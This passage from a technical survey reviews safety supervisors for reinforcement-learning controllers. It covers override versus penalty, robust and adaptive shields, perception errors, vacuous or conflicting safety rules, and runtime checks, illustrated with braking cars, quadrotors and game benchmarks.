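Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking experimentally. They had the controllers balance an inverted pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, counting the continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO separately, and trained each configuration ten times. All three supervisors used the same control-invariant set.

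None of the supervised learners broke the safety rule, while the unsupervised ones still broke it after their performance levelled off. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward on the quadrotor, and this supervisor intervened much less often than the projection filter. Penalising interventions gave the best results for both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the supervised learners earned more than the unsupervised average. Recording executed actions helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO.

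The ranking partly reflects what the learners recorded. In the main comparison, they recorded proposed actions without a penalty, the option most prone to action aliasing, and projection did much worse than replacement. Small rounding errors also sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless a designer already had a barrier function or a predictive filter.

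Later work makes that advice look too general. The results of Markgraf and colleagues suggest that much of projection's disadvantage comes from how the learner handles corrections, which a designer can change. The best form of replacement also varies. Krasowski and colleagues thought random safe actions might outperform a backup controller, but they cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the backup controller did better.

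### A penalty and an override on the same safety test

Haroon and colleagues (2026) directly compared a supervisor that overrides actions with a penalty on the same actions. Their controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next decision. Longer waits save communication and computing but are riskier because the machine keeps following an old command.

Both methods predicted the machine's tilt at the next decision and compared it with a threshold. If the prediction exceeded the threshold, the supervisor substituted the backup controller's command and the shortest wait, while the penalised learner carried out its own action and received a penalty. A Lagrange multiplier adjusted the size of the penalty during training. Haroon and colleagues trained each method three times per machine and evaluated each controller in 100 runs. They tested both the final model and the *best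 checkpoint*, the version saved when average reward per step was highest.

The table shows the share of time steps on which the actual tilt exceeded the threshold, and the average wait at the best checkpoint.

| Machine | Violations with override | Violations with penalty, best checkpoint | Violations with penalty, final model | Wait with override | Wait with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0.385 s | 0.304 s |
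| Cart with a pole | 0% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.308 s | 0.149 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0% | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0.281 s | 0.188 s |

The penalised learner was less safe on two machines and had shorter waits on all three. Haroon and colleagues explain that a learner under a soft penalty has to act more often as a precaution, while the override lets it commit to long waits. Training without the override also shortened the waits, by 21% to 46%. But that experiment also removed the supervisor's fixed penalty for interventions, so it does not isolate the effect of the override.

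The cart's low figures are misleading because its runs ended at 12 degrees, which was also the violation threshold, so a fallen pole could add almost nothing to the share of time spent in violation. Many runs of the final penalised model did end early. The quadrotor's threshold was 9.6 degrees and its runs ended at 30, so most of its violations were not crashes.

Haroon and colleagues report that the tilt never crossed the threshold with the override, and they describe this result as true by construction. Their proof does not fully support this, because it covers only the energy-like measure mentioned earlier, and the tilt can still grow briefly while that measure falls. The result therefore also depends on the evaluation runs.

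The supervisor's overrides also hid how much the controllers deteriorated. Between the best checkpoint and the final model, the quadrotor's average wait between decisions fell from 0.281 to 0.151 seconds, and the supervisor went from intervening on about 2% of steps to 12%. In another test, the pendulum's controller had to wait a fixed 0.4 seconds between decisions. The supervisor intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the backup did most of the balancing regardless of what the controller had learned.

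### From small benchmarks to larger machines

A proof that a supervisor keeps the system in a control-invariant set applies to large machines as well as small ones, if someone can compute the set. No such proof supports rankings of learning methods. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to complicated machines, because engineers often reduce these to simple models with an added disturbance. But their pendulum has two state variables and their planar quadrotor has six, and one step in finding the safe actions takes too much computation for larger systems. They also call for more research before anyone makes substantial claims about which method is best.

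The comparison between penalty and override came out differently on a larger machine, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, where Haroon and colleagues used SAC instead of DQN. The penalised learner had no violations, and its average wait was about 0.31 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.302 seconds of the learner with the override. They attribute the absence of violations to SAC, which kept the policy away from the limit by rewarding it for keeping some randomness. The violation rate of 35.40% therefore applies to one combination of algorithm and penalty, not to penalties in general.

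These tasks also make supervision easier. A pendulum or quadrotor earns the most reward near its balance point, far from the safety limit, so a good controller seldom needs correction. In a task like driving fast beside a wall, the controller earns more reward near the limit, so interventions may stay frequent and the way the learner records them matters more.

Penalising interventions has support beyond the original benchmark. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often beat fixed penalties or none. They also cite a 2025 study by Bejarano and colleagues that confirmed this on a real quadrotor. However, punished learners took worse paths in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, which is a reason to test the size of the penalty on each new task.

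## When the model, the sensors or the rule is wrong

Every guarantee described so far depends on its assumptions, and a supervisor keeps approving actions after an assumption has failed. For the car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, the least restrictive filter is designed for a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², so it starts braking 25 metres from the wall. If the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. It hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25), or about 12 metres per second.

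The filter's proof is correct for a car on a dry road, but the filter doesn't check whether the road is dry. A more cautious supervisor could have kept the car safe despite the same error. The backup controller that brakes at only 4 m/s² takes control 50 metres from the wall, and a road that allows braking at 5 m/s² also allows 4 m/s². However, it takes control just as early when the road is dry.

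### Guarding against the largest error

One remedy is to treat the model's error like a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and to plan for the largest one. Knoedler and colleagues tested this on a small real quadcopter. Their filter used a crude model in which the quadcopter obeys acceleration commands. A robust version of the filter simulated the next five seconds with 64 different sequences of acceleration errors and used the worst result.

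In six flights past an obstacle, the aircraft hit it every time under the filter that assumed a perfect model and never under the robust filter. The first filter also prevented collisions when the researchers made it intervene earlier, but they had to find a suitable setting by trial and error. In simulated races with a model car, where the disturbance was random noise, robustness lowered the crash rate only from 12% to 9%.

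The robust filter protects only against the 64 errors it samples, not every possible error. The designer also has to know how large the error can get. If the designer assumes the car can decelerate at 5 m/s², it starts braking 40 metres from the wall in all weather and still cannot stop in time on ice.

### Measuring the brakes during operation

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with a wide margin and let it shrink as measurements come in. In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a fixed point. A commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield works with a lower bound θ_min on θ and an upper bound φ_max on φ. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can brake at a rate of at least

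θ_min B − φ_max,

and the shield calculates the stopping distance from this rate.

Suppose the car's brakes work the same way, with B = 8. If the designer initially knows only that θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.3, the guaranteed braking rate is 4.5 m/s² and the car needs 44 metres to stop. If the designer later learns from measurements that θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.2, the guaranteed rate rises to 7 m/s² and the car needs only 29 metres.

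An engineer uses a theorem prover to show in advance that the shield is safe for any correct bounds. The proof must also show that tightening a bound never makes a permitted state forbidden. During operation, the machine only has to evaluate a formula.

Measurements are noisy, so a bound inferred from them may be false. The designer chooses a total failure probability ε, and every update of a bound uses up part of it. Suppose the accelerometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and one update is allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of failure. A single measurement then needs an allowance of 2.6 m/s², while the average of 100 measurements needs only 0.26 m/s².

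The program that picks the measurements must not have access to their values. Otherwise it could take 100 readings and keep the most favourable, which would invalidate the calculation of the allowance. Under these conditions, Feng and colleagues prove that a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

They tested the method on simulated trains, a robot that crosses a river at night and an aircraft that avoids another. No shielded learner crashed in training or testing, while unshielded learners crashed on average between about 94 and 987 times in training. In the aircraft task, learning the bounds raised the shielded learner's return from 4.5 with fixed bounds to 6.6, close to the 6.7 achieved without a shield.

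These simulators satisfied the shield's assumptions, but a real road may not. The shield assumes that θ and φ are constant, so it replaces a bound only with a tighter one. If the car measures its brakes on a dry road and then drives onto a wet stretch, the shield keeps the dry-road bound. Feng and colleagues can also handle a quantity that changes along the route, such as the slope of a railway track, but the designer has to know how much it can change per metre, and a sudden puddle would exceed that limit.

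### Shields built from estimated probabilities

Probabilistic shields need transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. Suppose a warehouse robot falls in 10 of 1,000 trials of a shortcut, and the shield must keep the probability of a fall at or below 1%. A shield that treats the 1% estimate as exact permits the shortcut. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the shortcut may well exceed the limit.

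Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this with a robust shield (2026). Their earlier shield limits the weighted average of the safety levels that the controller outputs. The robust shield calculates this average using the most harmful probabilities inside the intervals. For the shortcut, it uses a fall probability of 1.8% and blocks the move. If 100,000 trials produced 1,000 falls, the interval's upper end would be about 1.06%, so a robot with a limit of 1.1% could take the shortcut.

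The soundness theorem guarantees that every policy the shield accepts keeps the probability of breaking the formula at or below the limit p, for any probabilities inside the intervals, even if they change from step to step. The guarantee holds in the real environment if its true probabilities lie inside all the intervals.

If each interval misses its true value with probability at most τ and the model has ψ transitions, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. An overall confidence of 95% with 10,000 transitions therefore limits each interval's failure probability to 0.0005%, which stretches the shortcut's interval to more than 3%. The 95% is the probability that the samples produced a sound shield, not the share of runs that are safe. With an unsound shield, the robot could exceed the limit for as long as it uses that shield.

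The experiments covered video streaming, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields built from point estimates often missed it with small and medium samples, although the learners using them earned high rewards. With too few samples, the robust method sometimes could not produce a shield, because every action broke the limit in the worst case the intervals allowed. Each safety figure came from 15 test runs for each of three random seeds. That is too few to check a limit of a few per cent closely, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the test.

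*RECREG* offers three modes for different amounts of prior knowledge. All three use a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible, and let the learner take an action only if switching to the backup afterwards would carry a small enough risk. In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the safety guarantee holds from the first step. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities from experience. The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, and the guarantee applies once the estimates have converged.

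The model-based guarantee requires the learner to try every action in every state a number of times that grows as

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ).

Here H is the number of steps within which any danger must appear, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is a failure probability. With H = 30, ε′ = 0.01, δ = 0.01, 100 states and four actions, the expression is about ten billion. Real problems may need far fewer trials, because the bound covers the worst case. But "every action in every state" includes the dangerous ones, so a learner that gathers these data itself must repeatedly take the actions the shield is meant to prevent.

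In tests on small grid worlds and control tasks, the method reached the required safety level in almost every environment. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out any violations that occurred earlier, while the estimates were still poor.

### Adjusting a learned filter to its errors

A neural network that estimates how safe an action is will sometimes be too optimistic, especially in situations unlike its training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) corrects for this during operation with a *conformal* method, which uses a predictor's past errors to set the margin of error for its next prediction.

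At each step, the filter compares the safety value it predicted for the last action with the value it computes after the action. If it predicted 3.0 and then computes 2.4, it records an overestimate of 0.6. It sets an allowance q that covers most of the recorded overestimates, and allows the next action only if that action's predicted value exceeds q plus a small margin. Otherwise, a learned backup policy acts.

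The designer chooses how often the allowance may turn out too small, for example on α = 20% of steps. The filter then adjusts a working rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 20% to 16%, which makes the next allowance larger, and a success raises it from 20% to 21%. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%, even if the environment has changed.

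In a simulated driving task with image input, the car spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states rated unsafe when it had no filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 10%. The number of goals reached per run fell from 5.9 with no filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive filter.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It permits misses on a fixed share of steps, and a single miss may cause a crash. It also relies on the learned network to measure safety. If the network rates a state as safe both before and after the car enters it, the filter records no error, even if the car has hit something. The backup has no guarantee either, because it comes from the same network.

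*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) describes an earlier filter with stricter conditions. The filter predicts how other moving agents will travel and keeps the robot outside a zone of uncertainty around each prediction. In simulation, it reduced one learned controller's collisions by 80%. The filter sizes the zones from recorded journeys, so new journeys must follow the same pattern. The robot must also not change how the others move, an assumption that fails when pedestrians step aside for it.

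### Exploration with no prior knowledge

All these methods require some knowledge before the learner starts.

| Method | What the designer must have in advance | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier function (Knoedler and colleagues) | Equations of motion and the largest possible error | The sampled errors, over the simulated period |
| Parametric proofs (Feng and colleagues) | The form of the equations, true starting bounds and the type of measurement noise | Whole runs, with probability at least 1 − ε |
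| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | A simulator, and either the list of possible transitions or their smallest probability | The limit p on violations, with the chosen confidence |
| *RECREG*, model-based mode | A horizon within which danger shows, and many trials of every action | The limit on violations, with high confidence, after those trials |
| Adaptive conformal filter (Huriot and colleagues) | A trained safety network and backup policy | The long-run share of steps with too small an allowance |

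Some knowledge of this kind is necessary. Suppose one of two actions destroys a machine and the learner does not know which. Before its first step, the learner has the same data whichever action is destructive, so it picks the first action with the same probability x in either case. It therefore destroys the machine with probability x if the first action is the destructive one, and 1 − x if the second is. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee better than even odds of keeping the machine intact in both cases.

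Waiting helps only if it is known to be safe. Otherwise, it may do harm like any other action. If only one of n possible actions is safe and nothing indicates which, no algorithm can guarantee more than a 1/n chance of survival. By contrast, the theorem that no shield can be both strongly safe and strongly permissive holds even when the shield has a perfect model.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so a long period without accidents does not rule one out. If a robot never falls in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for the probability of a fall still reaches 0.37%. As with the PAC guarantees, a known minimum probability for every possible transition would solve this problem, but the trials do not provide that minimum.

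People often explore safely by taking small steps and watching what happens. This relies on prior knowledge that small steps have small effects. Feng and colleagues use such knowledge when they limit how quickly a track's slope can change. A person who tests ice by gradually shifting weight onto it also relies on the ice cracking before it breaks.

Much of this knowledge came from failures, such as those in simulations, past accidents or controlled tests. Safe exploration uses these failures so that the learner does not have to repeat them on the real machine.

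### Supervisors that share the controller's sensors

A supervisor with a correct model can still fail if its estimate of the state is wrong. Suppose a camera network overestimates the car's distance from the wall by 10 metres. On a dry road, the filter starts braking when the estimate is 25 metres and the real distance is 15, and the car hits the wall at about 13 metres per second. If the controller uses the same network, it gets the same wrong distance, so its agreement with the filter is not evidence that the distance is right. A separate radar would help, unless the same conditions cause errors in both sensors.

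If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10 metres, the filter can subtract 10 metres from every estimate. Few learned perception systems have such a limit, but engineers can measure how often the systems are wrong. The usual model is a *partially observable* MDP, in which the controller receives a reading whose probability depends on the true state. The controller's *belief* is the probability that it assigns to each possible state, given its past actions and readings.

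*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield for cases where engineers know how the machine moves but have to estimate its perception errors from labelled examples. Each estimated error rate has a confidence interval, so the same readings are consistent with a range of beliefs about the machine's state. The shield permits an action only if its probability of being safe meets a chosen threshold under every belief in that range.

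Their worked example has two states, which could be a dry and a wet road. Before the next reading, the probability that the road is dry is between 40% and 60%. The camera reports "dry" on 70% to 90% of dry roads and on 20% to 40% of wet ones. It now reports "dry". The lowest new probability of a dry road is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and by the same method the highest is 87%. If late braking is safe only on a dry road and the designer requires 90%, the shield forbids it.

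The researchers tested several shields on a simulated aircraft that follows a runway using a camera. A run failed if the aircraft strayed too far, and got stuck if the shield forbade every action. The table gives results for 20-step runs, with each shield set to minimise its failures. The unfavourable rates are the ones within the intervals that a search program found most harmful.

| Beliefs that the shield checks | Random error rates | Unfavourable error rates |
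|---|---|---|
| One belief, from average error rates | 35.5% failed, 15.5% stuck | 37.5% failed, 14.0% stuck |
| A sample of the possible beliefs | 26.5% failed, 26.5% stuck | 34.5% failed, 22.0% stuck |
| A set that contains all possible beliefs | 25.5% failed, 21.5% stuck | 27.0% failed, 34.5% stuck |

Even the most careful shield failed in a quarter of runs. Its formal guarantee is weaker still, because the permitted error applies at every step. If each action must be safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed chance of 20 safe steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The quality of the readings mattered more than the choice of shield. On a balancing task where each reading nearly identified the state, every shield the researchers could run kept 97% to 99% of runs safe. In a grid world where 50 states produced only three readings, the most careful shield failed in 6% of runs and got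 stuck in 80%.

Other shields don't need error rates because they track only which states are possible. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this with a partial model that includes every transition that could occur, and joins several small shields to limit the computation. These shields treat a very unlikely state the same as a likely one. When Scarbro and Mangal tried an existing shield of this type on the runway task, it blocked almost every run from the start.

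The intervals account for the limited number of labelled examples, but not for fog, which changes the error rates themselves. They remain valid when a new controller visits different states, because engineers estimate a separate error rate for each state. A single rate averaged over all the recorded images would no longer be right for the new controller.

### Altered observations

The search for unfavourable error rates covers only rates within the measured intervals, so its results show the effect of bad conditions but not of an attacker. The shield allows for the camera reporting "dry" on a wet road 20% to 40% of the time, but an attacker who can alter the camera's image can cause this error every time.

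The shield's memory then makes matters worse, because each "dry" reading multiplies the odds of a dry road by at least 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If the lowest probability of a dry road starts at 40%, five false readings in a row raise it to about 92%. This exceeds the required 90%, so the shield permits late braking on a wet road. Repeated readings are strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and an attacker or a dirty lens can make every reading wrong in the same way.

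A designer could widen the interval for the probability that the camera reads "dry" on a wet road so that it includes 100%. A "dry" reading would then never raise the lowest probability that the road is dry, so the shield would ignore such readings. That is the right response if an attacker may control the camera, but the car then needs another way to measure the road.

### Rules that permit the wrong behaviour

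A supervisor with a perfect model and perfect sensors enforces a mistaken rule just as reliably as a correct one. One common mistake is a rule that the controller can satisfy for an empty reason. An experiment in *RECREG* used the submarine game *Seaquest* with the rule that after picking up a diver, the submarine has to reach the surface within 30 steps:

G(diver → F[0,30] surface).

A submarine that never picks up a diver satisfies this formula no matter what else it does. Testing whether every trace satisfies the formula does not detect this problem, because a submarine that picks up a diver and stays down violates it. A better check is to count how often the condition before the arrow becomes true. If none of 10,000 runs included a diver, the absence of violations is not evidence that the submarine surfaces after picking one up.

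A rule can also be wrong because it omits a case. The rule that the car's distance from the wall must never fall below zero does not cover traffic behind the car. A filter that brakes at 8 m/s² satisfies the rule even if a lorry following closely can brake at only 4 m/s² and runs into the car.

The designer could add a rule against braking harder than 4 m/s² with a lorry close behind. The two rules conflict if the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, because it must brake at 6.7 m/s² or more to stop in time. The car can obey both if it starts braking 50 metres away. Ensuring that it brakes that early takes a filter computed from both rules together, as with the tank's level and valve rules.

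A second *Seaquest* formula contains a similar conflict. It allows the submarine to surface only with a diver on board and forbids it to run out of oxygen. If oxygen is low and no diver is within reach, the submarine has to break one part of the formula. Testing the formula for contradictions does not reveal this, because some runs satisfy both parts. Solving a game would reveal it if the model includes the possibility that no diver appears. If the model always has a diver nearby, the shield allows dives that end in the conflict.

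These mistakes also occur in supervisors that have no formula, where they are harder to find. Suppose a network learns to imitate a human intervener from 10,000 frames in which nothing dangerous happened. It learns to block nothing and agrees with the person on every frame. This is similar to the problem with the diver rule, except that the network has no condition whose occurrences someone could count. An omitted case looks like any other gap in the data, as the corner of the screen did in *Road Runner*.

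Conflicts between observers are also hidden, because to an engineer they look like a few wrong labels. If one observer stops the car whenever it gets close to the wall and another stops it from braking hard in front of a lorry, the recordings contain opposite decisions for similar situations. A network trained on them may learn a compromise that satisfies neither observer.

### Detecting a broken assumption

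A program can check a model during operation by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. The tank's shield assumes that at most 2 litres a second flow in. If the valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres and the level is 96 a second later, the assumption is false. The shield's guarantee no longer holds, but the tank has not yet overflowed, so there is still time to act.

The car gets no such warning, because under gentle braking a wet road that allows at most 5 m/s² behaves exactly like a dry one. The check can detect the difference only when the filter commands more than 5 m/s². This first happens 25 metres from the wall, which is 15 metres too late because the car needs 40 metres to stop.

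To find out in time, the car would have to test its brakes while it still has room to stop. If it brakes fully for a fifth of a second 45 metres from the wall, it slows to 19 metres per second on the wet road and has about 41 metres left, of which it needs 36 to stop. Such tests interrupt the task, but a controller can learn to make them when the information is worth the interruption. In Feng and colleagues' river task, the shield kept the robot out of the water until it had seen the bridge. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until the bridge came into view.

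Comparing sensors with each other can reveal some errors in the same way. If the wheel sensors measure 20 metres per second, the camera's distance estimate should fall by 2 metres every tenth of a second. This test catches an estimate that freezes, but it misses one that is always 10 metres too high, because that estimate still falls at the right rate.

Because sensor readings are noisy, a lower alarm threshold misses fewer errors but causes more false alarms. Suppose the accelerometer again has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the program checks it ten times a second. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 1.5 m/s², would sound by chance about every 37 seconds. At five, or 2.5 m/s², it would do so about every two days of driving. Both settings detect brakes that deliver 5 m/s² instead of 8, but the higher threshold could miss brakes that deliver 6. Frequent false alarms are also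 dangerous if they lead people to switch the system off, as the developers of the F-16's ground-collision system feared.

The adaptive conformal filter has a check of this type. After enough misses, its allowance becomes infinite, and the backup policy takes over until the working error rate recovers. Switching to the backup helps only if the backup does not depend on the assumption that failed. A backup that relies on braking at 8 m/s² won't work on the wet road, but one that needs only 4 m/s² still will if it takes over early enough.

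When no action satisfies every rule, the system needs a ranking of the rules that the designer has written in advance. For example, if the tank contains 96 litres and is filling at 3 litres per second, and the valve rule requires the valve to stay open for two more seconds, the level will reach 102 litres and the tank will overflow. Closing the valve at once would prevent the overflow, but it would break the valve rule and wear the valve slightly. The original formula joins the rules with "and", so both violations count the same and the supervisor cannot use the formula to choose the less harmful one.
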